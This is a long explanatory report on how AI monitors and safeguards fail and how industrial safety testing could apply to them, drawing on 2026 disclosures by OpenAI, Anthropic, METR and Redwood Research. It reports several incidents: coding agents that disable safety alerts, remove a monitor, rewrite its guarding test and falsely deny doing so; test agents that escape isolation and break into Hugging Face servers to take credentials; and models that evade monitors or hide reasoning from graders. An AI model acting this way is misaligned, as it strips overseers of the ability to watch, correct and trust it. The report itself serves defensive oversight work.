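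OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, which is a different problem from gradual loss of upkeep. The company said it would not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models behave well.

### When the traffic changes

Users can bring new topics, languages or kinds of misuse to a classifier that nobody has altered. Engineers can watch for this without checking every verdict. Leong compared a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set and raised an alarm if the two differed too much. The alarm worked properly in 87 percent of 800 simulated runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change. With the 100-score window, the alarm took about 40 requests on average to go off.

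These results probably overstate how well the method would work in service. The earlier requests were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so the change was large. Leong stresses that the experiment measured changes in scores, not loss of accuracy. False alarms also became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic like a real service's, unless someone recalibrated the alarm on representative traffic.

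The share of requests that a classifier blocks is a poor warning sign, because harmful content that the classifier misses does not change the number of blocks. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead trained probes to estimate from a classifier's internal state how likely each verdict was to be wrong. They then added ten kinds of harmful content that were absent from the probes' training data, one kind at a time, steadily raising the share of new content from zero towards 30 percent over 19,000 items.

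The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, when items of the new kind had reached a median share of 11.5 percent. At that rate of increase, about 420 of them would have arrived before the alarm. Updating the probes restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 repair attempts within a fixed budget for labelled examples, and in 87 when only the amount of available data limited the work. The remaining cases would have required retraining the classifier.

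### Outdated policies and thresholds

A classifier keeps applying the policy it learned in training, even if the company using it later changes its rules. Sandoval and Topcu tested this with a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Two of their three classifiers had not learned this rule. On one dataset, these two caught about 12 percentage points fewer violations of it than of the rules they had learned, although they still worked as well as when they were new. The third classifier had learned the rule and caught 91 percent of violations.

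Sandoval and Topcu's probes can also correct verdicts that are probably wrong under the new policy. These corrections nearly closed the gap on that dataset but only partly closed it on another. Someone must still write down the new policy and obtain labelled examples of it. In the experiment, a language model supplied the labels, which mostly agreed with human judgements.

Most classifiers produce a score, and a threshold determines which scores lead to action. A badly chosen threshold can remove much of the protection while the monitor runs normally. The robot monitor in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* missed 39 percent of violations at the sensitivity its designers had set, and detected only a quarter of cases where a person was too close.

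A threshold that suits a service can also become impractical as the service grows. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, a company with 100,000 actions a day has about 100 false alarms to review. At a million actions a day, it has about 1,000. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue immediately, but the monitor would also miss more harmful actions, and the company might not discover them for a long time.

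## What have AI developers' own failures shown?

Much of the evidence on how AI safeguards degrade comes from experiments and product documentation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed failures in the safeguards they use while training, testing and running their models.

### Reasoning that graders should not have seen

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. The grader is often another language model. If it can read the model's written reasoning as well as the result, it may give an attempt a lower score because the reasoning mentions something objectionable. The model could then learn to stop mentioning it without changing what it does. A monitor that later reads the reasoning would detect less of the objectionable behaviour, even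 though the monitor itself had not changed.

Hiding the reasoning from graders during training is therefore a control that protects later monitoring. It can fail silently, because training runs normally whether or not the graders have access to the reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its graders had had access to it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that commented on OpenAI's draft, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI found the mistake by building a system to detect such grading automatically and running it on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

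Anthropic had made a similar mistake with its models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing their reasoning to graders in 8 percent of training episodes. The damage depends on how strongly the reasoning affected the graders' scores, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's models were affected more.

OpenAI concluded that its own mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores. The models' monitorability score, a measure of how much a monitor can learn from their reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning and found that this was not enough to change the properties it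 measured. All but one of those experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says this evidence removed about 80 percent of its extra concern about deploying the models. Its remaining doubt is about test coverage. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases, this would affect 15 in every million attempts. The model might still learn to leave such remarks out, without any change in its monitorability score. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out such a small effect, because even two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree about 3 percent of the time if their instructions differ slightly.

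Small effects could matter because the training is so large. If it involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research thinks possible, and access to the reasoning changed 1 percent of the affected scores, the changed scores would cover about 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI treats the actual amount of training as commercially sensitive.

Redwood Research guesses there is perhaps a 3 percent chance that the training suppressed signs of dangerous goals. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals, which nobody could recover later, much like the records missing from Microsoft's logs.

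Catching the mistake in future does not repair the models OpenAI has already trained. Later models may also inherit their behavior, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones. Rewarding a model for its final answers can change its reasoning too, even if no grader reads it. Redwood Research thinks these two effects could easily matter more than the accidental grading, so even a scan that caught every such mistake would not guarantee informative reasoning.

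### Test environments with a way out

Companies test how well their models can break into computers, and often try to isolate these tests from the internet. A test can run the same way whether or not the isolation works, so a fault in the isolation may show only when a model reaches something outside the test.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its monitoring was a weak backup. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison of the three developers by a Spanish-language technology site, reports that the incidents were in a part of Anthropic's internal traffic of which it checked only a 0.2 percent sample.

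At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, the monitor examines one transcript in 500. If it chooses them at random, it would almost always miss an incident confined to a single transcript. It would have about an 18 percent chance of examining at least one transcript from an incident spread over 100, and the incident would have to span almost 350 for that chance to reach 50 percent. Sampling is much better at finding common problems. If a model misbehaved in 1 percent of a million transcripts, the sample would contain about 20 examples. The rate can therefore be adequate for estimating how often a model does something, but not for catching a rare break-in.

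In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained some of its credentials. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted its monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised actions, had not been active in those evaluations.

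OpenAI then greatly expanded its monitoring and tested the new monitors by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the point in the recording when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent validation of this result. The test was also easier than detecting a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already seen this one when it expanded the monitors.

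A real escape in September provides better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Diario TI, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. This one success shows that the monitors and human reviewers can work together, but not how many escapes they would miss.

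Isolation can also depend on another company. OpenAI disclosed separate incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during tests run by outside partners. One partner, the cybersecurity firm Irregular, had intended to isolate its tests, so the access meant that a safeguard had failed. The UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose, to make its tests more like a real attack. An engineer would therefore need to know what the testers intended before treating internet access as a fault.

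### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI published a report on two internal coding tasks in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to detect their misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the first to 3 October and the second to 6 October. Both came after OpenAI had begun expanding its monitoring.

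In the first task, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol decided that an instruction not to send workplace messages also covered safety alerts. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the monitor kept recording its findings, but the alerts no longer reached anyone. In the second, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor while copying code from another project. Its changes also defeated the automated test that should have guaranteed monitoring. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent wrongly said it had not.

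Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring and took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. Nothing stopped either task automatically, and OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately.

OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. As Zorz explains, OpenAI was still monitoring the agent but not the software it had launched. Someone who checked only the original agent would have found its monitor working normally.

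In these failures, the agents bypassed safeguards without approval from the people responsible for the work. Unlike engineers who disconnect a safety function while modifying a plant, the agents changed a safeguard that was monitoring them. The second case also shows the weakness of relying on the agent's own report, much as Buncefield's operators relied on a gauge that had stuck.

OpenAI has suggested that the agents may have followed instructions too eagerly without understanding why the monitoring mattered, or that they may have a specific tendency to evade it. The company says it lacks "a satisfying explanation", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI plans to compare how agents behave in matched situations, rerun them from the same point in a task, and examine their internal activations.

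How much protection a given level of monitoring provides depends on whether the gaps in it occur at random. Suppose agents work without a monitor 1 percent of the time. If the gaps are random, the monitor will miss about 1 percent of harmful actions because of them. If agents tend to disable the monitor just before they do something harmful, it could miss most harmful actions despite running 99 percent of the time. The two known cases are not enough to establish which is more likely, and neither report describes an agent disabling its monitor to hide an attack.

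OpenAI requires an automated reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, and has instructed the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each type of workload, and to shut down workloads that do not meet this requirement.

### How much of the agents' work did the monitors examine?

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1 percent of its coding-agent traffic was outside its monitor's coverage. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a much lower estimate for a wider group of agents. It was based on an exercise from 21 July to 11 August in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), a secondary account, explains what each of METR's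 figures covers:

| Estimate | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99.9% | Coding-agent traffic within the monitor's coverage, according to OpenAI | March 2026 |
| 75% to 94% | Internal agent traffic through the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, that OpenAI intended to monitor | On and before 21 July 2026 |
| 99.2% | The part of that traffic from internal Codex agents that OpenAI intended to monitor | On and before 21 July 2026 |
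| About 90% | The share of this eligible Codex traffic that probably did not fall into one known gap | May to July 2026 |

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives only the range of 75 to 94 percent. That range covers more than coding and dates from a later period than OpenAI's March figure, so it isn't a direct correction of it. The figures for Codex are a closer comparison. If OpenAI intended to monitor 99.2 percent of Codex traffic and missed a tenth of that, the monitor examined about 89 percent, leaving about 11 percent unmonitored, more than 100 times the share OpenAI had given in March.

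OpenAI's March statement may still have been accurate at the time. METR's estimate of the monitoring gap covers later months and is very uncertain, because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to measure it. The gap existed because the system did not monitor one type of event in the agents' sessions. OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before the exercise and fixed it while the researchers were there.

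METR also saw information suggesting that the monitor failed with an error on less than 0.2 percent of requests. Anyone watching that error rate could have thought the monitor was very reliable, while about a tenth of the eligible Codex traffic never reached it. To find the gap, someone would have had to compare the monitor's records with a separate count of what the agents did.

The range of 75 to 94 percent excludes OpenAI's agents on an internal research service, whose traffic METR could not measure. Reinforcement learning runs were also outside the monitoring system when the exercise began, although METR heard that OpenAI had monitored some of them between March and June.

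OpenAI said on 29 October that its monitoring now covers much more. It says it monitors all internal Codex traffic and, for models at least as capable as Astra, every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which a model can use tools. METR has not evaluated these claims.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI achieves full coverage with a first layer of activation probes, which use little compute and which it has tuned to flag as many suspicious cases as possible. A language model then reviews only the flagged cases and a random 5 percent of the rest. The random sample can help OpenAI discover what the probes miss, but it is unlikely to include any particular missed case. If the probes missed 20 serious incidents, the language model would review about one of them.

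Alerts may also fail to reach anyone in time. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges that it alerts the people responsible only during business hours, except when training its most advanced models, and that alerts are switched off for internal Codex traffic. A 40-hour working week leaves about three-quarters of the week uncovered. A warning 30 hours before an attack would be little use if it arrived on Friday evening and nobody saw it until Monday.

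Anthropic says in its August 2026 risk report that most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it does not publish coverage percentages. The monitoring system reviews transcripts afterwards, using models weaker than the ones it monitors. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic review about thirty summaries a week, and that a risk score can arrive after colleagues have approved an agent's code.

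In March 2026, David Rein of METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found a bug that left some agent activity unreviewed. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR later reviewed the August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. If METR is right, the safety record so far is weak evidence of how well the same monitoring would work with more capable models.

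### The limits of self-reported evidence

Almost all of this evidence began with a company's own records, and outside researchers could check only some of it:

| Failure | Safeguard that the company relied on | Extent of the gap | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's graders saw models' reasoning | Hiding the reasoning during training | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's analysis |
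| Claude models accessed real systems during tests | Isolation, with monitoring as a backup | Monitoring sampled 0.2% of the traffic concerned | METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Isolation | No monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations | No published validation of OpenAI's replay |
| Agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring | Monitors and alerts | Two tasks, and several launches of unmonitored software | Public accounts rely on OpenAI's report |
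| OpenAI's monitor missed some Codex activity | Monitoring of internal agents | About 10% of eligible traffic, May to July | METR estimated it from inside OpenAI |

The conditions of access to a company's systems can limit what outside evaluators publish. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove anything it considered sensitive, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR endorses every finding in the published version, so the summary is good evidence for the faults it describes, but much weaker evidence that there were no others. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

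Redwood Research says explicitly that its conclusion on accidental grading depends heavily on trusting OpenAI. It considers OpenAI's argument reasonable if the missing information would support the company's case, but would not find it at all convincing if OpenAI had chosen its evidence to reassure readers. OpenAI improved the evidence after reading the first version of the review, adding answers to the most important questions. Some of its claims still rest on information that it has not shared.

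An outside analysis that uses only public disclosures can repeat a company's mistakes. In June 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a typical AI developer, which they reconstructed from published documents. Help Net Security's account of their work includes OpenAI's figure of 99.9 percent. Four months later, METR's estimate suggested that the monitor had probably been missing about a tenth of the eligible Codex traffic around June. The researchers could not have discovered this from the published documents.

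Public documents are more useful for showing what a company has not explained. The same analysis found a published role with the authority to approve a model's temporary use before an audit was complete, but none with the authority to withdraw it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company assigned that job privately or not at all.

Companies can disclose only the failures they find. OpenAI discovered the accidental grading after building a tool to look for it, and a developer without such a tool might have made the same mistake and have nothing to report. Counting disclosures would therefore penalise the companies that look hardest. Google DeepMind has also described how it monitors its own agents, but the outside reviews that found specific faults were at OpenAI and Anthropic. The lack of similar findings about Google DeepMind is weak evidence that its monitoring works better.

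## Do industrial testing methods work for AI safeguards?

METR's published estimates show how much of the agents' activity OpenAI's monitor examined. The protection also depends on how often the monitor recognises harm in what it examines. If a monitor examines a share c of harmful actions and catches a share r of those, then:

chance of a miss = 1 − cr

This number is a monitor's equivalent of a shutdown valve's average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). The table uses an illustrative catch rate of 95 percent. The coverage figures are OpenAI's claim from March 2026 and the low and high ends of METR's later range, which applies to a wider set of traffic.

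| Coverage (c) | Chance of a miss if r = 0.95 | Safety integrity level with the same PFDavg |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 5% | 1 |
| 94% | 11% | None |
| 75% | 29% | None |

Level 2 would need a miss rate below 1 percent, so coverage and catch rate would both have to exceed 99 percent. Companies can usually measure only the share of all traffic that the safeguard checks, which equals coverage (c) only if the gaps occur at random.

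A harmful action that monitoring catches can still do damage if nobody responds in time. If harmful actions occur evenly through the week and alerts reach people only during a 40-hour working week, about 77 percent of those actions would get no prompt response, even if monitoring catches 99.9 percent of them.

### Planting known bad cases

The closest AI counterpart of a proof test is to plant known bad cases in live traffic and follow each one to the final alert. This corresponds to applying gas at the detector and waiting for the valve to close. A tester might have an agent try to send dummy customer records to an outside address they control. The attempt should follow the same route as real work, reach the monitor without a test label, and produce an alert that a person acknowledges. The tester records how long each step took and then tells the responders that it was a drill.

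If the monitor catches all n independent cases, the highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard misses none of 300 test cases, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its miss rate is just under 1 percent. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the tester would need 473 cases with only one miss to bring it back below 1 percent. The cases also have to differ from one another. If the 300 are ten scenarios, each reworded 30 times, they may provide little more evidence than ten cases, for which the limit with no misses is 26 percent.

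The result holds only for cases like the planted ones, in the places where the tester planted them. For example, OpenAI's monitor probably missed about a tenth of Codex traffic. Diario TI explains that the monitor did not review the events in which an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. If a tester had spread thirty cases at random over all the eligible Codex traffic, there would have been a 96 percent chance that at least one fell in this gap. If the tester had planted all thirty in short test sessions, they would probably all have missed it, because a short session never fills up enough for the agent to condense anything.

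Planted cases also cover only failures that someone has thought of. OpenAI has described a way to find others, in which a reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for subtle signs in users' reactions that something went wrong, even if the users did not realise it. This method relies on users' reactions, so it is probably less useful when an agent works alone for hours.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

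OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the most detailed monitoring system that any of these developers has made public. It has four automated layers, which use more computing power as a case moves up:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Flag suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, with many false alarms |
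| Model-based reviewer | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| Investigative agent | Reads the agent's full history and can run code in isolation to check what happened |
| Automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person |

OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewer, bypassing the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its work. Diario TI reports that in July the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

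Each later layer mostly receives only the cases an earlier one passed on, so the four layers work more like a sensor, a logic unit and a valve in one loop than like two redundant valves in one pipe. If each layer passed on 95 percent of the real cases it received, about 81 percent would reach a person. The extra layers exist to remove false alarms, but each one adds a chance of discarding a true alarm.

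The redundancy comes from combining monitoring with other kinds of protection. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models, and that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Removing that access eliminates part of the hazard, as Kletz recommended for chemical plants, but the isolation still needs testing. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

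OpenAI evaluates the monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, invented transcripts and audits of current internal traffic. Replaying the Hugging Face attack produced the early warning already described. In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI says the warning would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached outside services. The replay is evidence that the monitors can recognise the attack, but it is weaker evidence that live activity would reach them, because someone fed them the recording.

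OpenAI also compared monitors built on different models and found that those based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. It acknowledges that part of this advantage came from tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's account gives no numerical detection rates. Readers therefore cannot assign a value to r in the formula, though they can assign one to c for at least some traffic.

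### Failure rates that keep changing

Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate because many similar valves decay in similar ways over many years. An AI safeguard, however, may work equally well for months and then get much worse the day the company updates the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

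The frequency of demands is not stable either, because each new model may misbehave more or less often than the last. This matters because OpenAI relies on the models' good behaviour as the main protection when it releases them widely. OpenAI describes monitoring as "an additional layer of protection" in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

The industrial formula can't be used to calculate a safe interval between tests without a stable failure rate. But a planted case tests the safeguard as it is today, and running one costs far less than halting production to close a valve. A company can therefore test after every change to the model, the monitor or the software between them, and also run a few cases every day.

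Suppose a company plants 20 test cases a day for a monitor that normally catches 95 percent of them, and investigates whenever the monitor misses four or more in a day. If the monitor were still working normally, chance would trigger an investigation about once every 63 days. If the catch rate fell to 80 percent, the company would notice within two days about 83 percent of the time. It would not have predicted the fall, but two days is short compared with the months in which Equifax's inspection device failed to inspect encrypted traffic.

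### Attackers who look for the gaps

People who want dangerous help from a model can look for gaps in its safeguards by rewording a request until one version gets through, whereas a gas leak can't target a detector with a dead sensor. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, reports that in Google DeepMind's work on classifiers for cyberattack requests, known evasion techniques succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method tested.

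A safeguard must catch 300 out of 300 planted cases to show that its miss rate is below 1 percent. Even a 1 percent miss rate can be serious, because an attacker with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Closing the attacker's account after ten attempts would reduce that chance to about 10 percent, until the attacker opens another account. How fast the company responds to failed attempts therefore matters as much as the catch rate.

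Testers can also search for weaknesses themselves. OpenAI gives auditor agents considerable computing power to change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt the next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would have caught each behavior.

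An adaptive search of this kind does not produce a miss rate for real attacks, because the result depends on the auditors' effort and skill. Ordinary planted cases are still worth running alongside it, because even a simple one will reveal a monitor that has stopped receiving traffic and so misses even clumsy attacks.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a valve, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The test results therefore overestimated how often these models would misbehave, but they could still be used to rank the models, because those that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

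This is a serious problem for testing whether a model is safe, but a smaller one for testing a safeguard. Someone testing a monitor can write a bad action, or take one from a recorded incident, and see whether the monitor flags it, without waiting for the model to misbehave on its own.

The monitor may be a language model, however, and could treat an obviously artificial case differently from a real one. Real sessions with one action changed should be harder to recognise as tests than invented cases. OpenAI similarly has different models continue the same real conversation while another model simulates the software tools' replies. Inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the test, and newer models are better at spotting them.

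### Monitors with the same blind spots

Companies often monitor a model with another model from the same family. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check its coding agents. Models with similar training may have similar blind spots, so the monitor may fail to detect the agent's mistakes. This would be a common-cause failure, like the worn latches in both breakers at Salem.

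Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action only 1 percent of the time. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, the pair misses about 5 percent, so adding the second monitor only halves the share of harmful actions missed.

Using a very different monitor would reduce the overlap but could lower the catch rate. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with Terra and Luna shows that the choice of model can matter a lot. A second check that does not depend on a language model's judgement may work better. The network logs in OpenAI's last layer can show that an agent contacted an outside server, even if its written reasoning looked innocent. But that layer receives only cases that earlier layers have flagged, so the logs cannot help when the reviewer flags nothing.

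AI developers can measure how often safeguards fail together more easily than the oil industry, which had to read thousands of maintenance notifications to estimate this for its valves. A developer can run two monitors on the same 1,000 planted cases and count the cases both miss. In the example, the developer would find about ten if the monitors were independent and about 50 if they shared the blind spot. This test cannot reveal blind spots that the people who wrote the cases also have.

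### Agents that can change their own safeguards

The October incidents at OpenAI have no close industrial parallel, since a valve cannot disconnect its own alarm. Zorz reports that one agent had told the Astra agent never to disable the monitor. Astra weakened this instruction when it delegated the job, asking only that monitoring be kept "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Astra and the agent it delegated to then both took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that would pass only if the monitor was absent.

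OpenAI's response includes telling Auto-Review, its automated reviewer, to block such changes. That should help when Auto-Review recognises the change as a problem. Keeping the monitor, its list of recipients and its tests where the agent has no permission to edit them is more dependable. A planted case run by an outside team from a separate system would have failed after either of the October changes, regardless of the agent's own test results.

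METR and Redwood Research found a related weakness in July. According to Diario TI, the user's own software could switch off monitoring for new agents through two settings sent with a request. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the vulnerabilities found in that exercise and is still working on one. METR originally wrote in its notice that OpenAI had fixed them all, but corrected this on 29 October.

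Repairing a model also carries a risk that repairing a valve does not: penalising the model for what a monitor catches may teach it to hide its reasoning, as with the accidental grading. To keep its monitors useful, OpenAI leaves examples that set them off in the training data and does not change their reward.

### Hazards that arise between the parts

A planted case tests one path at one moment. It provides little information about who decides which cases to plant, or who can stop a model when an alert arrives. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for problems with this kind of authority in their reconstruction, mentioned earlier, of a typical AI developer whose coding agents can change its software. They used three methods in place of bow-tie diagrams and others that trace accidents to failed components, because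 control might be lost gradually, with no single failure to trace it to.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a planned system has someone responsible for each control and a way to tell them how it is working. The analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents described technical controls such as sandboxes and access restrictions in some detail, but did not specify who writes the policies these controls enforce. Someone inside the company may well have this job, just as someone may have the missing authority to withdraw a model.

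Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways an instruction could be unsafe even if every component works. In one example, the safety team orders an agent to stop after it has already done the damage. The team may have waited for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. OpenAI's limits on alerts outside business hours create this risk.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm that builds up through ordinary variation in how people and machines work. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns:

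- Several safeguards weaken together as managers respond to the same pressures, for instance by granting more exceptions and removing rules that rarely catch anything.
- A new model arrives overnight, but the monitor's settings still suit the old one.
- Code written by agents gradually becomes the standard against which reviewers and tests judge later code.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and checks whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

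Activation probes lost accuracy after developers fine-tuned the models the probes were monitoring, which is some evidence for the second pattern. The rewritten test in the October incident resembles the third pattern, though the rewriting happened within a single task instead of over months. Nobody has shown that the first pattern is occurring at an AI company, although it closely matches Rasmussen's account of how industrial practice drifts towards danger.

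The study generates hypotheses but does not test them. The researchers used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they say other analysts could reach different results from the same documents. They did not rank the hazards because the data they needed are not public. FRAM assumes nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it would not cover an agent that planned to evade its monitor. Several of the faults found at OpenAI in 2026, such as unreviewed events and emptied alert lists, were ordinary breaks in a path, and a planted test case could have revealed them.

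### Safety cases and the cost of stopping

A safety case can bring these kinds of evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, argue that a safety case should cover the whole system, not just the model. For a monitor, that would include the people who answer its alerts.

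In *New white paper* (2024), University of York researchers also ask whether "guardrails", the common term for AI safeguards, is too simple an idea, and they turn to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. The metaphor is misleading here because a roadside guardrail is a passive barrier, whereas most AI guardrails are active controls.

To be useful, the monitoring safety case that OpenAI plans to require would need to state what share of the activity the monitor examines, what it catches, who receives the alerts and how quickly they act, with a test result for each claim. It would also need to state when those results expire, because a case based on last month's model is weak evidence about this month's, much as a five-year-old calibration label is weak evidence about a gas detector.

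OpenAI plans to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. This would make the system fail closed, so someone would soon notice a missing monitor. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would cover warnings that arrive at night. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* lists as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

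Stopping work for safety reasons delays AI development. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune. OpenAI says that safety cases and other new requirements slow its releases. Smaller stoppages could matter more in the long run, because they affect staff every day. If a company ran 10,000 workloads a day and its automatic check wrongly reported a missing monitor in one of every 1,000, the check would stop ten legitimate jobs a day. Staff would soon ask for exemptions, just as operators tape down the reset button on a detector that keeps giving false alarms.

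OpenAI says it does not keep alerts on around the clock for all workloads because of false alarms. A rule that stops work will need a much lower rate of false alarms than one that sends a message. If the rule paused a job until someone had checked it, instead of ending the job, it would be less disruptive and staff would have less reason to seek an exemption.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are cautious about how well industrial methods can work for AI. They identify gaps between what engineers can show about autonomous AI systems and about conventional safety-critical systems, and expect that extending the usual methods may narrow those gaps.

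### Legal duties

The AI rules that Carlucci and colleagues reviewed in June 2026 concentrate on plans and assessments, whereas the licences of US nuclear plants set time limits for restoring safety equipment. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The researchers found that current regulation does not generally require companies to disclose operating data that would show whether their safeguards still work.

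They recommend regular reports on monitoring coverage, the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and how much code agents write compared with how much human reviewers can review. These measures resemble the leading indicators that HSE recommends for chemical plants. Because exact figures could help an attacker, the researchers propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

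Such a rule would have to define "monitoring coverage", because a company could report either OpenAI's March figure or METR's much lower one under that name. The regulator would need to specify which activity counts and require the company to compare the monitor's records with an independent count of that activity. An auditor with access could also measure the catch rate directly by planting test cases without telling the monitoring team.
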